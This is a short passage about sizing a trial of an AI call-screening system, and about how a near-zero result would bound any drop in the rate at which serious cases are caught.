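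A trial of this size would be useful even if it found no difference, because a result near zero would make it unlikely that the catch rate falls by more than about seven points. In the earlier example, where the AI misses 10% of serious cases, the catch rate had to fall by nine points to cancel the gain from better handling of flagged callers.
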